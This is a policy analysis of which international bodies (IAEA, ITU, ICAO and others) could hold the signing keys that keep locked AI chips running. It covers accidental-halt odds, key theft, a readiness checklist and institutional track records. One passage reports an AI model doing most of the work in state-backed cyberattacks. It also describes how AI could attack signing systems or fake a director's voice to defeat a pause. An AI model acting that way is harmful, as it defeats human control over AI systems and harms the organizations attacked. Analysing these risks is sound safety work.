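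ICANN budgeted roughly $10 million a year in the early 2020s for all the IANA functions, of which the root key is a small part. Its budgets don't list the cost of a key ceremony separately. A chip key holder with, for example, 25 staff at $150,000 each would spend $3.75 million a year on salaries, and two secure sites, audits and equipment might bring the total to $6–8 million. That is very little compared with the value of the chips, so cost doesn't justify relying on a single site or going without a deputy. The money also has to arrive on time. A reserve of two years' costs, perhaps $15 million, would have protected a signer from the kind of shortage that hit the OPCW.

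### How often the signers would stop the chips by accident

If each signer in a 3-of-3 scheme missed one weekly deadline in a thousand, rather than the one in a hundred assumed earlier, the chance of at least one accidental halt in a year would still be 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14%. That miss rate is already a demanding standard, equivalent to one miss per signer every 19 years.

By comparison, the jammed safe alone delayed one of the roughly sixty root key ceremonies so far. If each weekly signer missed its deadline that often, the chips would stop by accident in about 93% of years. One incident is a tiny sample, and a second site on standby would have helped, but it isn't safe to assume that signers would miss only one deadline in a thousand.

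Longer-lived signatures greatly reduce the risk of a halt, provided the bodies still sign every week. If each signature lasts two weeks, a body causes a halt only when it misses two deadlines in a row. If misses are independent, the chance of that is one in a million each time, or about 0.016% a year across the three bodies. Signing only once a fortnight loses most of this benefit, because a single miss still stops the chips and the only gain is having half as many deadlines to miss.

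| Rule | Accidental halt in a given year, if misses are independent | Bodies that must refuse to cause a pause | Time from deciding to pause until the chips stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3, signed weekly, valid one week | 14% | 1 | Up to one week |
| 3-of-3, signed fortnightly, valid two weeks | 7.5% | 1 | Up to two weeks |
| 3-of-3, signed weekly, valid two weeks | 0.016% | 1 | One to two weeks |
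| 3-of-5, signed weekly, valid one week | 0.00005% | 3 | Up to one week |

The last figure, equivalent to one accident in about two million years, is not credible, because it would be true only if nothing could ever stop several bodies at once. The COVID-19 pandemic stopped people travelling all over the world. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Five signers that buy the same HSM, run the same signing software or depend on the same donor can all fail in the same week.

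If one miss in twenty has a cause that stops all five bodies together, the chance of an accidental halt under the 3-of-5 rule is about 0.26% a year, some 5,000 times the figure in the table. Overlapping signatures have a similar weakness, because a fire or an unpaid budget can stop a body from signing for more than a week. If one interruption in ten lasts past the second deadline, the risk in the third row rises from 0.016% to about 1.5%.

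Of these designs, weekly signing with two-week signatures seems to offer the best trade-off. One body can still order a pause alone, and most accidental halts are avoided, but a pause takes a week longer to take effect. That delay matters in an emergency that unfolds over days, though a scheme that can take up to a week to stop anything is already poorly suited to one. The 3-of-5 rule is a much bigger change because three bodies must agree before any pause.

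### Thieves

Even a rich and technically expert company can lose a signing key, as Microsoft did. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of its keys to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated and concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable.

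Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped after the process contributed to a large outage, and did not set up an automatic system. A separate software flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open government mailboxes as well. The State Department noticed the theft before Microsoft did, and Microsoft still couldn't tell the panel how the hackers had obtained the key.

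A chip key holder would face the same temptation to leave an old key alone, because changing it risks an immediate, public halt, while the theft of an old key might never be discovered. The holder should therefore rehearse the change until it is routine. It should also publish every signature in a log that outsiders watch, and Buterin's optional blockchain check would keep a thief from using the key in secret. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a thief needs all three keys, but if the three bodies use the same HSM with the same flaw, stealing three may not be much harder than stealing one.

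International organizations have lost data through more ordinary mistakes. In 2019 attackers got into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna, including some at the human rights office. They used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that could have been fixed months earlier with an available update. The UN kept the breach from most of its staff until The New Humanitarian, a news organization, reported it in January 2020. In 2021 intruders entered UN systems again, apparently with an employee's password bought online. Bloomberg reported that the account had no second login check. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, confirmed in January 2025 that someone had taken about 42,000 records of job applications. The Red Cross, which is not part of the UN, lost data through an unpatched flaw in 2021–22.

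None of these thieves took a key from an HSM, and an institution that failed to protect its personnel database could still protect its keys. But an attacker can learn from leaked personnel files who works in the vault and who owes money. The slow patching and the failure to disclose breaches are more worrying, because if a key holder hides a breach, everyone keeps trusting signatures that a thief may be able to forge.

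Some attackers also turn up in person. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment in the boot of a car for breaking into its wireless network.

AI makes ordinary security mistakes more dangerous. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Models have improved considerably since then. An attacker in 2026 can search more networks for an old flaw and exploit a new one sooner after it is disclosed, so a UN agency that takes months to install a fix is much more exposed than it was in 2019.

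AI can't switch on an HSM that is locked in a safe with no network connection, but it can attack the computer that prepares the message for signing, the supplier of the HSM's firmware, and the website where the signatures appear. It can also imitate the director's voice on the emergency line. The danger would be greatest just after a holder decided to pause. The world's most capable AI systems would still have up to a week or two of running time left, and their owners would have strong reason to want the next signature.

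### A readiness checklist

A trial year of practice signatures is worth having, but it can't show that a body is reliable enough. A body that really misses 5% of its deadlines still has about a 7% chance of getting through 52 weeks without a miss. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, it would have to sign without a failure for about 58 years. An assessor should therefore look at how the body would cope with failures as well as counting them. A candidate is ready when it can show all of the following:

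- It has two sites in different countries, and each has signed alone, at less than a day's notice, within the past six months.
- Every role has two trained deputies, and neither one employer nor one government can supply everyone needed to sign.
- Staff made the key inside an HSM before outside witnesses, and have restored a working key from the backups at least once.
- The HSMs come from two manufacturers, and the body has a tested way to move to new ones when support ends.
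- The chips contain spare public keys, and the body has rehearsed a change of key on real hardware.
- A written limit says how many signatures it may make in advance, where they are, and who can release them.
- Every signature appears in a public log, and somebody outside the body checks it.
- The signing equipment has no connection to the office network, and outside testers have tried to break into both.
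- The body fixes serious software flaws within days and has a rule for disclosing its own breaches.
- Staff have practised receiving a genuine order to withhold, a forged one, and one given under duress.
- It has two years' running costs in hand, in more than one country's banks.
- It has signed every practice message for a year on time, including in weeks when the assessor made a site or a key member of staff unavailable without warning.

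## A nuclear-style agency: the record of the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. People who want international control of advanced AI often use it as a starting point. In spring 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an IAEA for "superintelligence efforts", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea.

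The IAEA inspects and reports, but it can't switch off a reactor or a centrifuge. Its record is therefore good evidence about whether an international body can catch a cheating state and contradict a powerful one, but poor evidence about whether such a body could keep withholding something that powerful states badly wanted back.

### From an inspection to the Security Council

A state's duties depend on its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, all members except the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain must accept inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Those five nuclear powers volunteer selected facilities for inspection, as Nuclear Engineering International notes in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, while India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspection only of particular items. The IAEA had safeguards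 agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025.

For an ordinary NPT member, the process runs as follows:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities.
2. Inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh and sample, and leave seals and cameras behind.
3. The agency's staff decide each year whether they can conclude that all declared material is still in peaceful use.
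4. If they find a violation, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council by a simple majority of the votes cast.
5. The Council can impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 and drew conclusions for 175 states (IAEA, 2025). It no longer draws conclusions for states that still have an old exemption for small quantities of nuclear material. Its Board called that exemption a weakness in the system in 2005.

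Since 1997, states have also been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare much more, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to places outside declared facilities. By June 2025, 144 states had one in force. Without one, inspectors are much less able to detect what a state may be hiding than to verify the material it has declared.

### How much material, and how soon

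The IAEA bases the smallest theft it must be able to notice on the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. An IAEA glossary from 2001 sets corresponding goals for how quickly the agency should detect a sudden diversion in states where it hasn't ruled out secret activities.

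| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

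*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a rule that the detection goal should roughly match the estimated time needed to make weapon parts. For the most dangerous materials, the goal is longer than that, so a state that had prepared everything else could finish the parts before inspectors were due to notice.

If an AI inspectorate aimed to detect violations within a month, a signer that renewed authorizations weekly could approve about four more weeks of a forbidden training run before the inspectorate raised the alarm. There is no agreed AI equivalent of the IAEA's 25 kg threshold, which the inspectorate would need first.

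### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the agency. It had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at the same site. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as a team photographed a convoy carrying away enrichment equipment. In September, another team found weapons documents and spent four days trapped in a car park because it refused to hand them back.

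The inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. The Additional Protocol grew out of the effort to fix this. An agency that inspected only registered data centres would make the same mistake.

North Korea tried to deceive the agency and failed. In May 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors analysed dust wiped from surfaces at the plant and found that there had been several operations over a longer period. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice in March that it would leave the NPT. The agency's Board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April.

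The agency did not back down, but it had little effect. A deal between North Korea and the United States froze the North's known plutonium programme from 1994. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its exit from the treaty the following month. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the first referral.

South Africa is the encouraging case. It built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. It declared its nuclear material but not the former weapons, which President F. W. de Klerk revealed in March 1993. It then opened its sites and records, and the agency reconstructed years of uranium production closely enough to find the declared amounts consistent. The work took about two years, even though nobody pressed the agency or resisted it. A body verifying a country's past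 use of AI chips should therefore expect to be slow even with full cooperation.

The IAEA made only one of its famous discoveries, North Korea's plutonium, mainly through its own laboratory work. Foreign intelligence exposed Libya's weapons programme in 2003 and Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, and exiles revealed Iran's enrichment plant. An AI inspectorate would probably also depend on governments for tips, and would need staff who could tell when a tip was false.

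### Contradicting the United States over Iraq

The agency faced that problem in 2002. The US government claimed that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, citing purchases of aluminium tubes and documents about buying uranium from Niger. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November. On 7 March 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the Niger documents were not authentic, that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges, and that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme.

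The United States, which paid the largest share of the agency's budget, ignored the agency and invaded Iraq with its allies less than two weeks later. The agency had been right. In 2004 a large American-led search concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

The US then opposed a third term for ElBaradei. American newspapers reported that US officials had listened to his phone calls, looking for material to use against him. But the US couldn't gather enough support for a replacement and gave up in June 2005, and ElBaradei stayed until 2009. In 2002, the same administration had got the head of the OPCW dismissed in 53 days.

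This is probably the best example of an international technical body standing up to its main funder on a matter of war. But it was easier than refusing to sign for a chip would be, because ElBaradei could point to physical evidence, such as the dimensions of the tubes. His report also couldn't stop the invasion, so the US had no urgent need to remove him.

### Iran, from exposure to war

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz. Once the plant was public, the IAEA's inspectors made good progress and established that Iran had concealed enrichment work from the agency for about eighteen years. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, three and a half years after the plant was revealed.

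In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and very extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States, the agency's largest funder, again ignored its findings when President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

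Director General Rafael Grossi told the IAEA Board in June 2025 that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, which they visited in 2019 and 2020. Iran never explained the particles to the agency's satisfaction. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

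The vote probably didn't cause the attacks, since nobody could have planned such a campaign overnight, but it did give the attackers a useful justification. Iran suspended cooperation under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had told the Board on 13 June that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but he hadn't condemned the two governments by name.

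The agency regained some access, then lost it. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on steps for restarting inspections, and inspectors got back into many undamaged sites. On 20 November the Board demanded fuller reports, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% just before the first attacks. That contains at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. By June, the agency could no longer give the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. Since the February attacks, it had visited only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr power plant.

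In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. One member couldn't vote because it hadn't paid its dues, according to the Daily Sabah's *Nuclear watchdog refers Iran to UNSC for first time in 2 decades*. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China, which voted against it, can veto any sanctions.

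The position had hardly changed by 13 November, when the agency sent its members another report. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors had visited Bushehr again in September but no other site. The agency aims to be able to account for nuclear material of this kind within a month, and by November it had gone 17 months without doing so.

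The IAEA was deceived about Iran before 2002. It has been under pressure from both sides since, and has mostly resisted it. The main finding of its November report was that it couldn't rule out diversion of nuclear material. This is different from finding that Iran had diverted any, as the Iranian outlet Tabnak stresses in its introduction to the report's text.

A weekly key holder could not give an answer like that, because if inspectors lost access to a large stock of chips, it would have to either sign by the deadline or stop the world's chips without proof. The people who write its rules should therefore decide in advance how it will respond to lost access, for example by withholding its signature after 30 days without an inspection.

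Locked chips would have one advantage over centrifuges. Iran's decision to shut out the inspectors did not stop any of its centrifuges, though bombs had already wrecked several of its enrichment plants. A government that shut out a key holder would lose the use of its locked chips when the last authorization expired.

### Who pays, and a director who wants another job

The agency has about 2,500 staff, and its regular budget was between €400 million and €450 million a year in the mid-2020s. A little over a third of that budget goes to safeguards. The United States pays about a quarter of it, and China is the second-largest payer. The working capital fund, which covers gaps when members pay late, holds about €15 million, less than two weeks' spending.

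The US has used this dependence before. In September 1982 the agency's General Conference, where all members meet, rejected Israel's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the US suspended its payments. The US returned in 1983, only after the agency had confirmed Israel's full membership. The risk remains, since Boston 25 News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* notes that the Trump administration has left or plans to leave several UN agencies.

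Grossi's candidacy to succeed Guterres as UN Secretary-General also exposes him to pressure from the permanent members of the Security Council, any of which can block him. They include the agency's largest funders and governments with strong views on Iran and Ukraine. The General Assembly had advised candidates who lead UN agencies to take leave during the campaign. His rival Rebeca Grynspan did so, but Grossi stayed at the IAEA, according to Regroup Playbook's *The Race for Secretary-General Just Narrowed To Two Clear Frontrunners*.

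There is no good evidence that he has distorted a finding to win votes. Russia criticized him during the race for refusing to endorse its account of attacks on a Ukrainian nuclear site, which suggests the opposite. In the straw poll of 30 November, he received seven votes in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

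Outsiders can't check Grossi's motives. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complained that the June report on Iran gave much less detail about the location of the uranium than Grossi had given in interviews. There may be a good reason, such as limits on what the agency could verify, but a director who is running for office invites suspicion. A key holder should bar its head from seeking any post that governments fill until several years after leaving the job.

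| Test | IAEA score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | The largest payer could exhaust the reserve within weeks |
| Competence: keeping a key | 1 | It runs seals and cameras that protect their data cryptographically, but has no record of signing to a deadline for others |
| Competence: judging AI | 0 | Its expertise is nuclear |
| Balance | 2 | The US, China and most regions belong, but a Western-led group can pass resolutions when many others abstain |
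| Past conduct | 3 | It contradicted its largest payer over Iraq and went on working |

The last score is generous. An assessor who gave more weight to 1982–83 would make it a 1, because the agency would then have a record of both giving way and resisting.

### Would the model work for AI chips?

Part of the case for copying the IAEA is that large training clusters physically resemble nuclear facilities. They use a lot of power and need cooling, so they are hard to hide. War on the Rocks, an American security journal, outlines an agreement under which the US and China would declare large training runs in advance. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when the two didn't match.

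Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, made the political case for such an agency in July 2026. He argued that the IAEA, by working inside the places that handle nuclear material, gives countries without a nuclear industry an assurance they could never obtain alone. AI companies already let the British and American governments test their models, and he argued that a multilateral body could offer the same assurance to all other countries. He also pointed out that Washington and Moscow looked just as unlikely to cooperate in 1953, four years before the IAEA opened.

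In a chip-key scheme, an agency like the IAEA would be more useful supplying evidence to the signers than acting as a signer. If its inspectors also held a key, any of their findings could stop an industry, and governments would fight much harder over who was appointed and what the inspectors were allowed to see.

Private utilities own many of the world's reactors, including those in Japan, and the IAEA inspects them because their governments have accepted the duty on their behalf. Critics object that private companies own most AI chips, but this precedent makes private ownership less of an obstacle than it seems. Secrecy is a more serious one. The same cluster may serve a company's products, secret research and the military, and War on the Rocks warns that checking a training run could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Disagreement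 over inspections helped prevent a complete nuclear test ban in 1963, when Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven.

Data centres also replace their chips after a few years, while a reactor can run for decades. And 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is now, but developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. If these improvements halved the computation needed for a given capability each year, then after four years a fixed limit would allow models that would have needed 16 times the limit at the start. An AI agency would need the power to change its thresholds every few months without a new treaty, and governments rarely give an international body that much freedom.

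The NPT's unequal duties are a bigger problem. The treaty lets the five nuclear powers keep their weapons and choose which facilities to offer for inspection. The same bargain for AI would exempt the US and China, where companies build most of the frontier systems, and leave the agency to inspect countries that matter much less. Buterin's blanket signature would bind both the US and China, but the IAEA's history gives no reason to think they would accept it, because the agency's founders never got the great powers to accept equal inspection.

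Finally, the agency took far longer to build than Accascina's four years suggest. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953 and it opened in 1957, but the NPT's general duty to accept inspections came into force only in 1970, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997. On the same timetable, an AI agency proposed today would open in 2030 and gain a general right to inspect in about 2043, roughly a decade after locked chips could be in wide use. Accascina would begin with a small unit, using existing UN staff and facilities, to evaluate models that AI companies submit voluntarily. The unit could be running within a year or two, but it would see only what the companies chose to show it.

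## The ITU and other existing UN technical agencies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in Geneva, could be the civilian signer among Buterin's "major international bodies" because it has no military role. It has coordinated communications between countries since 1865, beginning with telegrams. It now registers radio frequencies and satellite orbits and writes technical standards, including the one that defines the digital certificates most of the internet relies on.

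The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency in Montreal, is a less obvious candidate than the ITU, but unlike the ITU it already runs a cryptographic service for governments worldwide.

### Who runs the ITU and who pays

The ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, mostly companies and universities. Only the states vote at the plenipotentiary conference, which meets every four years, and the others attend as observers (Internet Society, *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026*, 2026). The conference elects the Secretary-General, the other top officers and a 48-seat Council that governs between conferences. A chipmaker can therefore join and help write standards, but it can't vote in these elections.

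Each state chooses how much to pay, in units of 318,000 Swiss francs a year. According to ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond*, the United States paid for 35 units in 2024, Japan 30, Germany 25 and China 20. The ITU budget for 2026–27 is based on about 356 units in total, so the US would supply 9.8% of the states' contributions if it still pays for 35. That is only about 7% of all revenue, because the ITU also collects companies' fees and other charges. Losing the US contribution would hurt, but the ITU could survive it much more easily than the OPCW or the IAEA could survive losing more than a fifth of their money.

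The ITU also earns about a fifth of its revenue from charges such as satellite filing fees and publication sales. Charging chip owners for authorizations in the same way would be a mistake, because the ITU would lose that income whenever it paused the chips, which would give it a reason not to pause them.

### Writing a certificate standard and running a signing service

The standard is called X.509. The ITU and two other standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have developed it together through nine editions since 1988, according to Lemaire's *History of X.509*. An X.509 certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain name, such as a bank's web address. It includes an expiry date and the issuer's name, so a browser can check the issuer's signature before trusting the site.

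*Information technology*, the ITU's summary of the standard, also includes revocation lists, which cancel certificates before they expire, and attribute certificates, which record what their holders may do. An attribute certificate is therefore close in form to a device-specific licence for a chip.

Other organizations do nearly everything else. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a group of engineers open to anyone, adapted X.509 for internet use, as ICANNWiki's *X.509* notes. An industry forum sets rules for the organizations that issue website certificates, which hold the private keys and do the signing. Every website's certificate would keep working if the ITU closed, but if a large issuer closed, its customers' websites would start failing as their certificates expired.

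The ITU knows a great deal about specifying what a valid signature should look like but has little experience of issuing signatures by a fixed deadline. It could still help a chip scheme by defining a common format for authorizations, so that American and Chinese chips could check the same message.

The ITU's newer work on AI agents is closer to the problem. In July 2026, with the backing of 54 governments, it launched a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. Its security experts now have 25 work items on AI agents, up from eight a year earlier, including work on ways to suspend an agent. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that standards can't determine who must follow them, who inspects, or what the penalties are.

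The same article gives an example of why identity matters. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone for 18 days. An issuer of device-specific licences would face the same problem if it couldn't tell one chip or owner from another.

### Dubai, New IP and the 2022 election

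In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty. The ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, had promised decisions by consensus. One night the chairman asked for "the feel of the room" on a resolution about the internet and declared that most delegates supported it. The next day Iran forced a vote on a clause about states' right of access to telecommunication services, which passed by 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions. The US announced that it would not sign the treaty. Eighty-nine states signed at the conference and 55 did not.

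A majority of the ITU's members could vote to lock AI chips over the objections of the US and its allies, but the vote couldn't bind those countries, so the states that make the chips could refuse to take part.

The next big dispute began in 2019, when the Chinese technology company Huawei, with Chinese telecom operators and a government ministry, proposed a replacement for the internet's basic protocol, called "New IP", to ITU standards groups. Huawei argued that the existing protocol would not cope with future uses such as holograms and remote surgery. Western governments and many internet engineers thought the design would give states more control over networks. In March 2020 the Financial Times reported that the design included a "shut up command" that would let a central point cut off traffic to or from an address. The proposal failed to win consensus by the end of 2020, although related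 ideas came back under other names.

The result is mildly encouraging, because a powerful state and its largest telecom company couldn't push a contested design through. But the resistance came from other members and outside engineers. The Secretary-General at the time, Houlin Zhao of China, had publicly defended Huawei in 2019 against American security warnings, saying there was no proof for them. He may have been right about the evidence, but the head of an institution that holds the keys shouldn't take sides over a company from their own country.

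In the 2022 election for ITU secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, ran against Rashid Ismailov, a Russian who had once worked for Huawei. She won by 139 votes to 25, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia also lost its seat on the ITU Council. Few states seem to have wanted a Russian in charge that year, so the vote is weak evidence of whether an ITU head could defy a major power.

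### Rulings without a switch

The ITU's clearest decisions against powerful states come from its Radio Regulations Board. The Board's 12 elected members hear disputes about frequencies, and the ITU's constitution requires them to serve as "custodians of an international public trust" rather than as representatives of their countries.

Iran complained to the Board that SpaceX's Starlink satellites were providing internet service in the country without a licence. From 2023 the Board repeatedly took Iran's side and called on the US and Norway, the governments that had registered the satellites, to have the service stopped. The terminals kept working, and Iranians used them to get round their government's internet shutdowns. In 2024 the Board told Russia to stop signals that appeared to come from Russian territory and were interfering with European satellites. Russia denied responsibility.

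The Board showed some independence in these rulings, since one went against the ITU's largest funder. But it faced little pressure over them because governments could ignore them, as they could the IAEA's findings on Iraq.

The Starlink case also shows the danger of giving a key to a body that applies rules literally. The radio rules require a government's permission for such terminals, so the Board had a sound legal basis. If it had been able to switch the terminals off, it would have helped a government cut its own people off from the outside world. An ITU that issued device-specific licences for AI chips could similarly disable the chips of anyone whose government withdrew a permit.

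ITU members seem comfortable with an agency that can't enforce much. In May 2026 the ITU Council adopted a resolution, presented by the United Arab Emirates, condemning Iranian attacks on telecom infrastructure. It proposed to monitor, assess and report on the effects, according to *ITU Council adopts historic UAE-led resolution condemning Iranian attacks on civilian ICT* (2026) by WAM, the Emirates' state news agency. The European Union went to the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference worried about interference with satellite navigation. It asked for more technical help from the ITU and wanted the agency to stay within its mandate, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026).

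### What the Doha conference decided

The ITU's latest plenipotentiary conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, re-elected Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). Seizo Onoe stayed on as head of standardization. The US and China both won seats on the Council for 2027–2030, but Russia is not on the list in Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026).

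The governments agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and help developing countries build skills, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). None of these priorities involves inspecting data centres or authorizing chips. They continue the ITU's existing work. ITU's *REPORT ON PP RESOLUTION 214 (BUCHAREST, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in preparation, alongside start-up competitions, school clubs and a share in running the secretariat of the UN's new AI panel. This work gives the ITU people who understand AI in telephone networks, but not people who can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

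The dispute from Dubai continues. In January, Belarus, Tajikistan and some Russian companies proposed further steps towards revising the 1988 treaty, according to RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026). Two days before the Doha conference, African states filed a proposal to change how the ITU reviews the treaty, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The EU opposed both a new treaty conference and any substantive revision.

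Of the 179 states that attended the ITU conference, 158 signed its Final Acts. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the ITU's closing announcement didn't explain how the internet disputes ended, and that only authorized users could open the provisional text. An institution that held the chip keys would need to be much more open about its decisions.

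### ICAO's passport directory

An electronic passport contains a chip with the holder's details and photograph, signed by the country that issued it. A border officer's machine can check the signature only if it has the right public key, and it may meet passports from any country. ICAO has run a shared directory for this purpose since 2007:

1. Each country makes a top-level signing key and guards it closely. It uses this key to certify the working keys that sign passports.
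2. The passport office signs each passport's data with a working key.
3. The country gives ICAO its top-level certificate, traditionally at a formal ceremony in Montreal. It then uploads the certificates for its working keys, along with lists of any that it has revoked.
4. The directory checks that each new certificate traces back to the country's top-level key, and publishes it.
5. Border agencies download the certificates into their own systems and use them to check passports.

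The directory contains no travellers' details and no country's private keys. Roughly a hundred governments and other issuers take part, including the US, China and the UN, which issues travel documents to its staff. They fund the service through fees and oversee it through a board. ICAO has contractors run the computers, first a Singaporean company and later Germany's state-owned printer, Bundesdruckerei.

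ICAO also signs something itself, a master list of countries' top-level certificates that it publishes for border agencies.

ICAO's Public Key Directory is the best evidence that a UN agency can run shared cryptographic infrastructure among rivals. American and Chinese passports can both be checked with certificates from this service, which neither country controls. But each country keeps its own key, so it gives up very little power by joining. ICAO can't invalidate a passport by refusing to sign, and the directory could go offline for days without closing any borders, because border agencies have their own copies. Some also use lists that other governments publish, such as Germany's.

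Joining the directory doesn't guarantee that a country will use it, either. In 2018 two US senators complained that American border officers still lacked the software to check passport signatures, although the US belonged to the directory. A chip scheme wouldn't have this weakness, because a locked chip would automatically check the signature on its authorization.

ICAO's general security is less reassuring, given the theft of its job applicants' records.

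### Belarus and MH17

On 23 May 2021, Belarusian air traffic controllers falsely told a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius that there was a bomb on board and directed it to Minsk. Police there arrested two passengers, the opposition journalist Roman Protasevich and his girlfriend.

ICAO's Council, whose 36 member states keep representatives in Montreal, met four days later and ordered an investigation. The first report, in January 2022, found that the threat was deliberately false but couldn't establish who was behind it. Belarus had failed to provide important records, and investigators hadn't been able to interview the controller who handled the flight. He had left the country, and his testimony and recordings later let ICAO conclude that senior Belarusian officials had arranged the diversion. The Council condemned Belarus on 18 July 2022.

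The investigators were right to wait for better evidence, but 421 days passed between the diversion and the condemnation. An institution that signed chip authorizations every week would have faced 60 deadlines in that time. The case might never have been settled if one man had stayed in Minsk. A company or government suspected of running a dangerous AI system could withhold its records in the same way.

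The case of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 took even longer. A Russian-made missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before ICAO's Council in March 2022, and Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September.

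To its credit, the Council ruled against Russia, a nuclear power that had stopped taking part. But Russia had already lost its Council seat in the 2022 election, and the ruling couldn't force it to pay anyone.

ICAO has been much softer with China. It let Taiwan attend its assembly as a guest in 2013 but not in 2016, after relations between Taipei and Beijing had worsened. ICAO had limited room to choose, because keeping Taiwan out follows the UN's general position. But in January 2020 it made its own decision to block people on Twitter, including researchers, who criticised Taiwan's exclusion.

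### Scores

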